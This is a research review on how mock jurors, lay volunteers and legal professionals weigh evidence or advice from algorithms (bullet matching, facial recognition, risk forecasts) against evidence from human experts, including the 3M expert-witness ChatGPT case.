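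When most answers are near the top of a scale, a gain in trust is harder to detect than a loss. Participants could have chosen any of five lower answers if the software had made them think the examiner was unreliable, but hardly anyone did. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a supporting algorithm does not badly damage mock jurors' trust in an examiner, but much weaker evidence about whether it increases that trust.

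The algorithm had more room to affect verdicts, at least when the bullets matched. In those versions 62% of participants convicted, compared with 7% when the result was inconclusive and 5% when the examiner ruled the gun out. But only 182 people read about a match, 75 with the algorithm and 107 without. With groups that small, a difference of up to about 14 points in the conviction rate could easily be due to chance.

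Participants also estimated the probability that Cole committed the crime and the probability that the gun was involved. These estimates varied strongly with the examiner's conclusion but little with the algorithm. Rogers and VanderPlas found no sign that people mistook the match score for a probability, as they had worried would happen. Such a mistake would have produced estimates near 34% for a score of 0.34.

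Many participants who read about the algorithm felt they understood it less well than the examiner's method. On a five-point scale, 81% gave one of the top two ratings to their understanding of the examiner's method, but only 61% did so for the algorithm. Nearly all of them still found the algorithm's developer credible, which somewhat fits the public defenders' fear that jurors accept software they can't follow, but they were just as ready to believe the human examiner. They may have had no reason to doubt either witness, since the transcript had no opposing expert and did little to challenge the science.

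An earlier experiment with FRStat, a program that calculates likelihood ratios for fingerprint comparisons, gives another reason not to assume that jurors follow a program's output closely. Rogers and VanderPlas report that Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) gave mock jurors FRStat ratios ranging from 10 to 100,000, and that the jurors' estimates that the defendant had left the print did not differ significantly across that range. The jurors seem to have taken any ratio in that range to mean a match and paid little attention to its size.

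Rogers and VanderPlas proposed making the transcript less favourable to the examiner by adding tougher cross-examination, error rates and examples of wrongful convictions. This should spread the ratings out, although the result would then apply to jurors who have heard a serious attack on firearms evidence. The researchers also announced a short follow-up study to test other ways of asking the questions, including numerical chances and bets. A bet is promising because it has no "extremely reliable" option that everyone can choose, and it is closer to behavioural trust than a rating is.

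### When the expert admits to using AI

Unlike the bullet experiment, a small student project found that the expert lost credibility. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a thesis presentation at the University of Lynchburg in Virginia, Hooper (2026) gave each mock juror one of four short descriptions of a trial with a psychopathic defendant. Participants judged guilt, recommended a sentence and rated the expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned that the expert had used AI.

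The project also looked at the expert's gender and at whether the scientific evidence included brain images, but neither explains the fall in confidence. Gender had no significant main effect, and the reported effect of the images was on how psychopathic the defendant seemed. The abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the fall. It reports that learning about the AI lowered stated trust, but not that it changed anyone's view of guilt or the sentence.

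Judging from the abstract, Hooper seems to have told every participant about the AI and compared ratings before and after. Two kinds of evidence, each with a male or female expert, would account for all four descriptions and leave no separate group whose expert did not use AI. People who rate an expert, learn one new fact and then rate the same expert again may conclude that the fact is supposed to matter. To check for this, half of the participants could instead be told that the expert had consulted a colleague. If confidence fell just as far in that group, AI would not be the reason for the drop.

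There is much more evidence from outside the courtroom. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared people and organisations that disclosed using AI with others that did not. Those who disclosed it were trusted less in all 13 experiments. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust in these experiments fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when firms disclosed AI use in advertisements to investors, and by 20% when graphic designers disclosed it to clients.

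Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing the use of AI makes work seem less legitimate, meaning that it departs from what people consider a proper way to do the job. They found that the loss of trust went beyond algorithm aversion, so a low opinion of AI's work does not fully explain it. A client may think a design looks good and still feel that the designer should have drawn it. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

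This explanation suggests why a firearms examiner might escape the penalty. Jurors expect a forensic scientist to use instruments, and the examiner in the bullet experiment had already compared the bullets by eye, so running a program as well might look like extra care. A psychologist who asks a chatbot what to think about a defendant would be handing over the part of the job the court is paying for. Nobody has tested this directly, and none of the roles Schilke and Reimann describe is an expert witness.

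The penalty may also depend on how the expert discloses using AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some disclosures of AI use lowered trust. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* notes that the penalty could fade as AI becomes more common and reliable. Jurors who use AI at work every day may not be surprised that an engineer does too.

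Experts who don't disclose that they used an algorithm also risk losing trust. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who used AI were trusted less when somebody else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves. Expert witnesses are unusually vulnerable to exposure because opposing lawyers can demand their working documents and question them under oath.

### The 3M expert and his ChatGPT prompts

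This happened to an engineer in a Texas lawsuit in 2026. In January 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and damaged nearby homes. Survivors sued the manufacturer 3M, arguing that it had not properly inspected the factory's gas detection system. 3M denied responsibility and paid Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering $90,000 to write an expert report.

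Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs' lawyers found out. One of them noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition, his questioning under oath before trial, for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. In one exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

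In *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, Koebler (2026) published the prompt in which Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional expert witness report" that would show 3M to be 0% at fault. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026).

3M tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called him to testify. Irish Legal News' *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*, relaying Koebler's reporting, says he stood by his credentials but admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had produced most of the report. The jury found 3M 30% responsible for the explosion and awarded 24 plaintiffs $61.5 million on August 10, 2026. 3M plans to appeal.

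The coverage includes no juror's explanation of the verdict, so it doesn't show whether 3M lost because of ChatGPT. ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers, who presented the verdict as a judgment on 3M's inspection work. One called it a message to vendors who do only part of the job.

Earlier juries had disagreed about 3M's liability for the same explosion. 3M (2026) reports in a quarterly filing that juries found it partly liable in June and November 2025. *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (Martínez, 2026) reports that the jury in the next trial cleared the company on May 7, 2026. Comparing that trial with the August one doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the plaintiffs and jurors were different, and the jurors may also have heard different evidence and arguments. Since both 2025 juries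 had found 3M partly liable, a third such verdict in August needs no special explanation.

Even if jurors did react to Autenrieth's testimony, AI was only one of several things they could have disliked. He had asked for a report with its conclusion fixed in advance, his question about the equipment made him seem not to know the subject, and the other side had to press to find out his method. Jurors might have been just as unimpressed if he had sent the same instructions to a junior engineer and put his own name on the draft.

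An experiment could separate the effect of using AI from the effect of passing off someone else's work. One group of mock jurors would read about an expert who copied most of a report from a chatbot, a second about an expert who copied it from a junior colleague, and a third about an expert who wrote the report without help. The chatbot and the colleague would have received the same instructions and produced the same text. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of AI, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of passing off someone else's work. To test the effect of being caught, half of the experts who copied could disclose it in the report and half could reveal it only under questioning.

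### Software that measures and software that writes

"The expert used AI" could describe both the examiner in the bullet experiment and the engineer in Houston, but they used software for very different jobs. The bullet algorithm does one narrow task, and the same pair of scans should give the same score whichever side is paying. Researchers can test it on thousands of bullets of known origin and count its mistakes. The examiner also compared the bullets before getting the algorithm's score, so a disagreement would have been visible.

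A chatbot that drafts an expert's opinion has no comparable error rate. Its answer depends on what the expert asks for, and an instruction to show that a client is blameless can shape the entire report. A chatbot may correctly explain how gas detectors work, and a capable one may draw on more knowledge than the expert has. But a juror who reads the report cannot tell which statements reflect the expert's own investigation, and the expert may struggle to defend reasoning they did not develop.

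Judges have started to make a similar distinction. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a federal judge in Washington State ended an Army nurse's lawsuit over a supplement after concluding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false, bot-generated citations. By contrast, Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that a federal court in New York accepted an expert who had consulted ChatGPT only after finishing his report.

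Using a chatbot as a late check protects the expert's independence, but it does not validate the chatbot. A favorable answer from ChatGPT about a product design is weak evidence unless somebody knows how often it would also give a favorable answer about a bad one. An experiment could test whether mock jurors notice the difference between a chatbot and a validated tool. The same examiner would report the same bullet match in two versions, one confirmed by software with a published error rate and the other by a general-purpose chatbot.

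## Facial recognition matches labelled as a computer's or a person's

In the fingerprint and bullet experiments, a human examiner always reported the match, so none of them compared a machine with a person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) made that comparison in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They showed volunteers pairs of faces with a decision about each pair, and varied only whether they said a computer or a person had made it. But the volunteers were matching faces for themselves, with no crime or witness to consider and no verdict to reach.

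### From a photograph to a ranked list

A police search starts with a probe image, usually a still from surveillance footage. The software locates the face and turns it into a string of numbers, or faceprint. It then compares this with the faceprints of photographs in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. The database may hold mugshots, driving licence pictures or images from the internet. The software returns the highest-scoring photographs as a ranked list, and an officer or analyst decides which of them, if any, to pursue.

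A list of candidates from a facial recognition search is a weaker finding than the word "match" suggests. Unless the software sets a minimum score, it returns the closest faces in its database even when the culprit is not there, and the top candidate is then only the nearest lookalike. *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a New Jersey Supreme Court opinion, describes two searches from a murder investigation in Jersey City. Each returned ten candidates, and the officer's report called the outcome "a positive match". Five pictures of the defendant took the first five places in one list, and he came eighth in the other.

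The scores can be hard to interpret even for the people who run the searches. In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, Rouse discusses the Florida drug case of Willie Lynch, in which the software used stars to show how likely a match was. Lynch's photograph had one star, but the analyst did not know how many stars were possible or what one star meant.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the probe image. According to Rouse, US government tests under ideal conditions found that many commercial algorithms ranked the right person first in a database of 12 million photographs 99.9% of the time. Surveillance stills are often blurred or badly lit, and police sometimes edit them, for example by pasting in open eyes where the suspect's were shut. New York detectives once had an unusable video of a shoplifter who looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of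 Harrelson and made an arrest. A juror would need to know a good deal about a particular search to judge how much to trust its result.

### Why jurors may hear only from a witness

The public defenders told Jin and Salehi that a jury often hears only about the eyewitness identification that follows a search. Rouse, who teaches law at New York University, calls this "witness-washing", because it presents a mix of human and machine decisions to the court as purely human. At Lynch's trial, a detective testified that he had obtained Lynch's name through investigation and then looked at pictures of him in a "known database". In a 2017 Maryland case, the appeals court held that the software's reliability did not matter, because the computer's identification was not itself evidence.

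A witness is a poor check on facial recognition software. The search picks people out because they resemble the culprit, so the resulting line-up may include an innocent person who is unusually easy to mistake for the culprit. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a search returned her picture and a witness selected it, although she was eight months pregnant and the carjacker was not. Lesley (2026) counts 14 publicly known wrongful arrests that followed false matches (*In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*).

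Rouse also wrote that no prosecutor had ever tried to introduce a facial recognition identification as evidence. That is too strong, at least now, because courts in Maryland and Minnesota have excluded such evidence. *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (Berman, 2026) reports that a Maryland appeals court ruled a facial recognition identification inadmissible because the state disclosed it late and did not lay an adequate foundation. In Minnesota, according to Lesley, a judge excluded facial recognition results because the algorithm did not "consistently produce accurate results". Rege, in *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, recalls being an expert witness at a hearing on whether to admit such evidence in Ramsey County, Minnesota, and argues that the technology is past its experimental phase but should serve as an investigative tool,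 not a "smoking gun". Some suppliers seem to agree about its limits. In an Ohio murder case covered by the German technology site heise's *USA*, the software came with a notice that its results could not be introduced in court.

The New Jersey ruling could lead the defence, rather than the prosecution, to bring facial recognition before juries. The prosecution described the search as an "investigatory tool" that it would not use at trial, but in June 2026 the court unanimously required it to disclose which tools the police had used and how, though not, at that stage, the source code. Fasciale explains that the defence might use this information to challenge the witnesses' identifications or to suggest that someone else on the list was the killer. If so, jurors would first hear about the software from a lawyer attacking it. Their reaction would be hard to predict from an experiment in which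 the prosecution confidently presents a match.

### The same decision from a computer or a human

Howard and colleagues ran their experiment over five days in May 2019, with 376 paid volunteers from Maryland who had come to test biometric equipment for a separate study. Working on paper, the volunteers rated 12 pairs of difficult photographs on a seven-point scale, from −3 (absolutely certain that these are different people) to 3 (absolutely certain that this is the same person). The researchers excluded 33 volunteers who made mistakes on two easy pairs of celebrities.

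Of the 343 who remained, 120 saw only the faces. Another 120 also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and read that a human had made these decisions. The last 103 saw the same kinds of label but read that a computer had made them. In both labelled groups, half the volunteers saw a given pair marked "same person" and the other half saw it marked "different people". The labels were therefore right about half the time, but the volunteers did not know this.

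Before they started, the volunteers answered one question, which asked the computer group whether they trusted a computer to identify a person and the human group whether they trusted a human to do so. The table shows these answers, as stated trust, beside a measure of behavioural trust, which is how much more often the volunteers judged two faces to be the same person when the label read "same person" than when it read "different people".

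| | Computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the source to identify a person | 56% | 53% |
| Did not trust it | 8% | 18% |
| Effect of the label when the photographs showed one person | 5.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Effect of the label when they showed two people | 8.7 points | 8.3 points |

More volunteers said they distrusted other people than said they distrusted computers, yet the labels had almost the same effect whether they were attributed to a person or a computer. Howard and colleagues present this as a contrast between what people say and what they do. The results do look that way, but the evidence that volunteers distrusted people more is weak. The shares who answered "yes" were nearly equal, so the difference rests on a 10-point gap in the "no" answers, which is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size.

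The equal effect of the labels is also less certain than the table suggests. For pairs that showed two people, the labels changed answers by about 8.5 points on average, and the published test result (*F* = 14.76) implies a standard error of about 2.2 points across all 223 volunteers who saw labels. Comparing one half of these volunteers with the other doubles the standard error to about 4.4 points, for a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. The difference between the computer and the human was 0.4 points, but the experiment could have missed a true difference as large as the average effect of the labels themselves. It gives no sign that people preferred either source, and it rules out only a very strong preference.

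The study gives much better evidence that labels of some kind influence people. When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 25% of the time if they were labelled "same person", 17% if they were labelled "different people", and 19% if they had no label. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the labels were right half the time and so helped about as often as they hurt.

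The volunteers gave weight to worthless matches, and gave them about the same weight whether they were labelled as a computer's or a person's. This is automation bias without algorithm appreciation, as defined earlier.

### How a label changes a judgment

A label could affect people in two ways. It might distract them from the faces, so that they become worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Or they might look just as carefully but require less resemblance before they say "same person". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of true matches that people call "same" and *F* the share of non-matches that they call "same". If *z* converts each share into units of the normal distribution, then:

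sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish pairs of faces that show the same person from pairs that show different people. The criterion measures how much resemblance they require before saying "same", so a lower value means they say it more readily.

Howard and colleagues found a sensitivity of 1.24 with "same" labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.39 without labels. These differences could easily be due to chance. The criterion was 0.16 without labels, 0.05 with "same" labels and 0.27 with "different" labels. The volunteers seem to have told faces apart as well with labels as without, but the labels changed how much resemblance they needed to judge that two faces were the same person.

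The labels moved the average rating by only 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale, though Howard and colleagues say that they moved judgments by a full step. The larger figure comes from the middle of the scale, where changing the label had about as large an effect as counting "not sure" as a "same" answer. That could sway an undecided person, but most people's ratings did not move by a whole point.

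The volunteers may have reacted to the words on the label before they thought about its source. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment with a fictitious algorithm that was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People followed its labels even when the researchers told them to ignore the algorithm. If a label sways people that automatically, naming a different source may have little effect on their answers.

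Labels also seem to matter more when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decisions swayed people more when the faces were masked. Dim footage of a hooded figure might have a similar effect, and the police are most likely to need software for footage like that.

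Howard's experiment described the person only as "a human". Volunteers may have pictured a friend or a shop assistant checking identity cards, while a jury would more likely hear from a trained examiner. Since jurors gave more weight to fingerprint evidence from an experienced examiner, an expert's label might well have had more influence than the computer's. Calling the computer "a system that the FBI uses" could instead have strengthened the computer's influence.

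### A confidence score and a criminal record

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which 149 American adults, recruited online, played the part of the person who reviews a facial recognition search. In each of two searches, they compared a picture of a robber with three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, and then said which of the three, if any, had committed the crime. All three candidates were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

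In one search, each candidate came with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. Participants gave the face scored 98 an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the face scored 90 and 3.20 for the face scored 84. But the scores had no visible effect on whom participants accused. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8% chose the 90 and 33.6% chose the 84.

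In the other search, each candidate was given a personal history, also assigned at random. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. This time the information did affect participants' choices. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions, 22.6% chose the Coast Guard veteran, and 26.2% chose the man who had been in prison, even though that gave him an alibi. The researchers suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the dates.

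Oddly, the scores changed the ratings but not the choices. Participants had read that a higher score meant the algorithm found the face more similar, so when asked how similar it looked, some may have just restated the score. The scores didn't directly answer who committed the robbery, so for that question they may have gone back to the faces. All three scores were also high, so a participant who treated anything above 80 as a good match would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

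The study could also have missed a modest effect by chance. With 110 people choosing among three candidates, the share who pick any one of them has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true share for the candidate with the highest score could be over 40%. The participants were not very attentive either. At the end, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when sorting six statements about the candidates into true and false.

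An experiment in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), a Glasgow doctoral thesis, gives some support to the idea that scores have little effect on decisions. Participants saw an AI's labels with figures for how different the two faces were. The figures did not help them trust a label less when it was wrong, and had no effect on their decisions. Mock jurors similarly treated fingerprint likelihood ratios of 10 and 100,000 much alike.

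These results do not establish that a criminal record influences people more than a machine's opinion does, because the two searches also differed in the race of the faces. The faces were all white in the search with scores and all Black in the search with personal histories, while 69% of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and may rely more on other information when they do. The experiment also did not test whether participants would have followed a person's opinion more closely than the software's, because no candidate came with a score from a human examiner.

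### Help from a system that is usually right

In the experiments so far, following the machine didn't help people. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested a case where it could help, using a simulated facial recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Their 160 participants, all Americans recruited online, first judged 40 pairs of faces alone. They then learned how accurate the system was, saw three examples of its decisions and judged another 40 pairs with its answer on the screen.

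With the system's help, participants' average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. They would have scored 95% by copying the system, which made two mistakes in 40 pairs. Some participants overruled it when it was right, and some failed to notice when it was wrong. A small number got all 40 pairs right.

The 130 participants who had said beforehand that they trusted the system to help them improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 points for the 30 who had not. Participants also rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10. The more their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the larger the share of their earlier errors they tended to eliminate, with a correlation of 0.32. The trusting group still averaged below 95%.

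In this study, unlike in Howard's experiment, stated trust was correlated with behaviour. But Carragher and colleagues could only measure trust, not assign it, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gain. The benefit also depended on the system's accuracy. If it had been right only half the time, the people who trusted it most would probably have done worst.

Many people overruled the system, but overconfidence doesn't explain why. On average, participants estimated their own unaided accuracy at about 64%, well below the 82% they achieved, and the system's at 88%. Perhaps seeing two faces that look obviously different is more persuasive than a general belief that the system is better.

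Carragher and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer help from a computer or from another person if they did the task again. In an earlier experiment with 101 people, 50 chose the computer and 51 chose a person. In the new experiment, only 33 of the 160 chose a person. The earlier group answered after using the system, while the new group gave these answers before using it, just after seeing examples of its work. Either the timing or the examples could explain the difference, so whether a survey finds that people prefer humans or AI for matching faces may depend heavily on when and how it asks.

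Participants overruled answers from the computer, but this doesn't demonstrate algorithm aversion because nobody in these experiments received the same 95% accurate advice from a person. People often give too little weight to advice from other people too. Telling half of the participants that the answers came from an examiner who was right 95% of the time would show whether they overrule a computer more often than a person.

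Wrong AI advice seems to mislead professionals as well as novices. Ng gave professional face matchers and novices the same test with AI support, and both groups did worse on pairs where the AI's advice was wrong. This matters at trial because jurors may assume that an examiner who reviewed a search formed an opinion independent of the software's.

### From matching faces to weighing testimony

None of the people in these studies acted as jurors. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, a Texas project that compares facial recognition with an eyewitness, would have come closer, but its abstract for a student poster session in April 2025 describes only a plan. Searches of the web and research databases turned up no results from the project, and no completed experiment that showed facial recognition evidence to mock jurors.

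If results do appear, and mock jurors convict more often on the software's match than on the eyewitness's, that alone would not show automation bias, because the software may deserve more trust. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, had 237 people watch six videos of real crimes and then try to pick out each culprit from six photographs. FaceNet, a free facial recognition system, compared frames from the same videos with the same photographs. It was better than the human witnesses at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, whether or not the video was clear and whatever the culprit's race. However, the comparison covers only six culprits, and choosing among six faces is much easier than searching millions.

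The face-matching studies are most relevant when jurors compare faces themselves, which they sometimes do. The Florida court that upheld Lynch's conviction pointed out that the jury had compared the detectives' photograph of the drug seller with Lynch in person and with confirmed pictures of him. Jurors who do this after hearing about a declared match are doing much the same task as Howard's volunteers. They may see a resemblance they would otherwise have doubted. They could then count the match twice, once as testimony and once as their own observation.

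Facial recognition may also be the machine evidence that jurors feel most able to overrule. Few people think they can compare DNA profiles or scratches on a bullet, but when Howard and colleagues asked volunteers whether they trusted themselves to identify a person, 73% said they did. A juror who looks at the two photographs and sees different people might reject a correct match, as some of Carragher's participants did. Jurors may depend much more on the software or the examiner when the recording is too poor for them to judge.

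These findings are harder to extend to testimony that jurors cannot check. Howard's volunteers saw a two-word label and answered within seconds or minutes. Jurors hear a witness explain the match and a lawyer attack it, and have to combine it with everything else they know about the case. They also have to decide whether the defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, not just whether two faces look alike. A small push towards "same person" might not matter if the defendant has a strong alibi, but it might decide a case that rests on the recording alone.

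Researchers could connect the two tasks with a mock trial in which a neutral witness reports that either a program or a trained examiner matched the defendant to a surveillance image. Half of the mock jurors would see the two pictures and half would not, and a control group would see the pictures without hearing of any match. If the reported match raised estimates of guilt only among jurors who saw the pictures, its effect would come mainly from changing how they saw them. If it had the same effect on both groups, jurors would be relying on the source's conclusion, and a difference between the program and the examiner would then be some evidence of which they trusted more. Researchers have already compared algorithmic with human advice on facial matches, but the participants were police and legal professionals deciding whether to issue a warrant.

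## Police, lawyers and judges given advice by an algorithm or a person

Police and legal professionals make decisions before a trial, such as whether to search a home, and after it, such as how long a prison sentence should be. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) asked 1,019 Americans from these fields to make three such decisions in October and November 2022. Some participants received advice from an algorithm, and others received the same advice from a person. None acted as jurors or saw a trial. But unlike the fingerprint, bullet and face-matching studies, this research both varied the source of the advice and gave participants a crime to consider.

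About 42% of the participants were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals, 29% had worked in law enforcement and 22% had other legal jobs. Some had held more than one of these roles. Fewer than 3%, or roughly 29 people, were judges.

### Forecasting a new crime

In the forecasting experiment, participants read short profiles of eight real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge, earlier convictions and juvenile record. The researchers avoided obvious cases by choosing defendants with middling scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own.

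Some participants read that this second estimate came from an algorithm, which computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had based on thousands of past defendants' records. Others read that it came from a judge with more than ten years' experience of criminal cases, or from a survey of 286 "people like yourself". The estimate was the same whatever the source.

Participants gave the judge's advice about 12% more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's about 6% more weight than the judge's. Chance would rarely produce either difference. Kennedy and colleagues also found that final forecasts were 6 points further from the survey's advice than from the judge's. Forecasts were about 1 point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

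The two measures agree better than they seem to. The algorithm's advice got 6% more weight than the judge's, which is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone whose first forecast was 20 points from the advice would move only about 1 point further for the algorithm. A shift that small is hard to detect in final forecasts, which also depend on where each person started. The algorithm's advantage is probably real, but it would seldom change a decision.

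Participants trusted themselves more than any adviser, and 79% gave the advice less than half weight. This helps to interpret Carragher's face-matching experiment, in which people overruled a computer that was usually right. Nobody in that experiment got the same advice from a person. Some people in the forecasting experiment did, and they discounted it too.

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019) had already given members of the public much the same task to test whose forecasts people follow. Their working paper, *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, became a journal article in 2022. The table compares their national sample with the professionals.

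| | Police and legal professionals | National sample of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the advice less than half weight | 79% | 72% |
| Extra weight for the judge over the survey | 12% | 7% |
| Extra weight for the algorithm over the judge | 6% | 6% |
| Distance from the survey's advice, compared with the judge's | 6 points further | 3.5 points further |
| Distance from the algorithm's advice, compared with the judge's | 1 point closer (not significant) | 2 points closer |

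Professional experience seems to have made people more dismissive of the survey, but it did not change how much more weight they gave the algorithm than the judge. The 1-point and 2-point figures in the last row are too close to indicate a change.

The professionals had reason to expect the algorithm to be accurate, since they read that it drew on thousands of records. But Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward report that people trusted algorithms even when told little about them, and even after reading that humans were just as good at the task. If participants believed that statement, they can't have trusted algorithms only because they assumed algorithms were more accurate. Logg, Minson and Moore likewise found, in *Algorithm appreciation*, that laypeople follow advice more closely when they think an algorithm produced it.

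Waggoner and Kennedy (2022), in *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, repeated the forecasting task with 395 online workers. Some of the advice was close to the defendant's COMPAS score and some was random, but this made no difference to the results. The workers apparently could not tell informed advice from arbitrary advice, whatever its source. Howard's volunteers had the same problem with labels that were right only half the time.

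### Searching a suspect's home

In the warrant experiment, participants imagined being a judge deciding whether to let investigators search a robbery suspect's home. Each participant read that one of three sources had identified the suspect: an anonymous informant who had seen surveillance footage on television, an eyewitness who had looked through a book of mugshots, or a facial recognition program that had evaluated the footage. The stated confidence was 75% in every case. Participants rated how likely they would be to issue the warrant on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely".

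Overall, about 48% leaned towards issuing it and 42% leaned against. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, support was about 5 points higher for both the program and the eyewitness than for the informant. Both differences were statistically significant, but 5 points is only a fifth of one step on the original scale.

The program and the eyewitness had nearly identical effects, which contradicts the statement in Kennedy and colleagues' introduction that participants relied on the algorithm more than on eyewitnesses. With about 340 people in each group, and assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, which would be typical for such a scale, the margin of error is 4 to 5 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest preference for either source, though not a strong one.

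Giving every source the same 75% was a good choice because participants did not have to guess how confident each one was. It also made the program's output easier to interpret than the similarity scores from a real search.

The decision also differs from a juror's. An American judge needs only "probable cause" to issue a search warrant, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Someone might think a facial match justifies searching a suspect's house and still refuse to convict on it.

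### Choosing a sentence

The defendant in the sentencing experiment had no criminal record and had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but an adviser considered the defendant a low risk and recommended 2 years. The advice came from the prosecutors, a probation officer, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm "developed by judges and computer scientists". Participants chose a sentence between 1 and 20 years, and the researchers measured how far it was from the recommended 2 years.

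Participants' sentences were closest to the advice when it came from the prosecutors or the probation officer, who had almost the same effect. Sentences were significantly further from the advice when it came from the judge or the algorithm than when it came from the probation officer. The judge and the algorithm did not clearly differ, but with about 255 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about seven months if the standard deviation of the sentences was, say, 3.5 years.

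Kennedy and colleagues suggest that prosecutors were influential because they usually argue for punishment, so a lawyer who hears one recommend 2 years instead of 5 may conclude that the case for leniency is strong. This explanation has nothing to do with trust in machines. Real judges may also rely on prosecutors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a 1975 study of judges setting bail. The judges claimed to consider many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

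Kennedy and colleagues also suggest that participants were wary because American courts do not yet use AI to recommend sentence lengths. That could explain the result for the algorithm but not for the judge, since asking a judge how long a sentence should be is not new.

### What participants said about algorithms

After the forecasting experiment, participants explained in their own words why they had or had not trusted the advice. Some of the explanations did not match what they had done. One person wrote, "I have no idea what it's calculating", but gave the algorithm slightly more weight than other sources received. Another wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. A third wrote that "Algorithms are good" but gave the algorithm's advice no weight.

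The warrant experiment produced similar contradictions. One participant distrusted the facial recognition data because it "can be biased on race", but was still likely to issue the warrant. People who read about facial recognition used fewer words suggesting good reason for a search than people who read about the informant or the eyewitness, but they were as willing to issue the warrant as those who read about the eyewitness.

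These examples show that stated trust can be a poor guide to an individual's behaviour. They do not show how often the two differ, because the researchers chose the quotations and did not report how closely stated and behavioural trust were related across all participants. Some mismatches would be expected in any sample this large.

For the group as a whole, participants' answers about the forecasting advice matched their behaviour. A computer analysis of tone found that they wrote slightly more positively about the algorithm than about the judge or the survey, and they also gave the algorithm's advice the most weight. Their comments about the algorithm were more extreme, including both the warmest and the harshest.

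Participants expressed their clearest negative views at the end of the survey, when they commented on the growing use of algorithms to advise on sentencing and bail. More of them were negative than positive, often because they thought an algorithm lacks human intuition or empathy. But this question was about policy, and a lawyer could believe that an algorithm forecasts reoffending well and still object to using it to help decide who goes to prison. Participants did not get a matching question about advice from judges or probation officers, so their answers can't show that they distrusted algorithms more than people.

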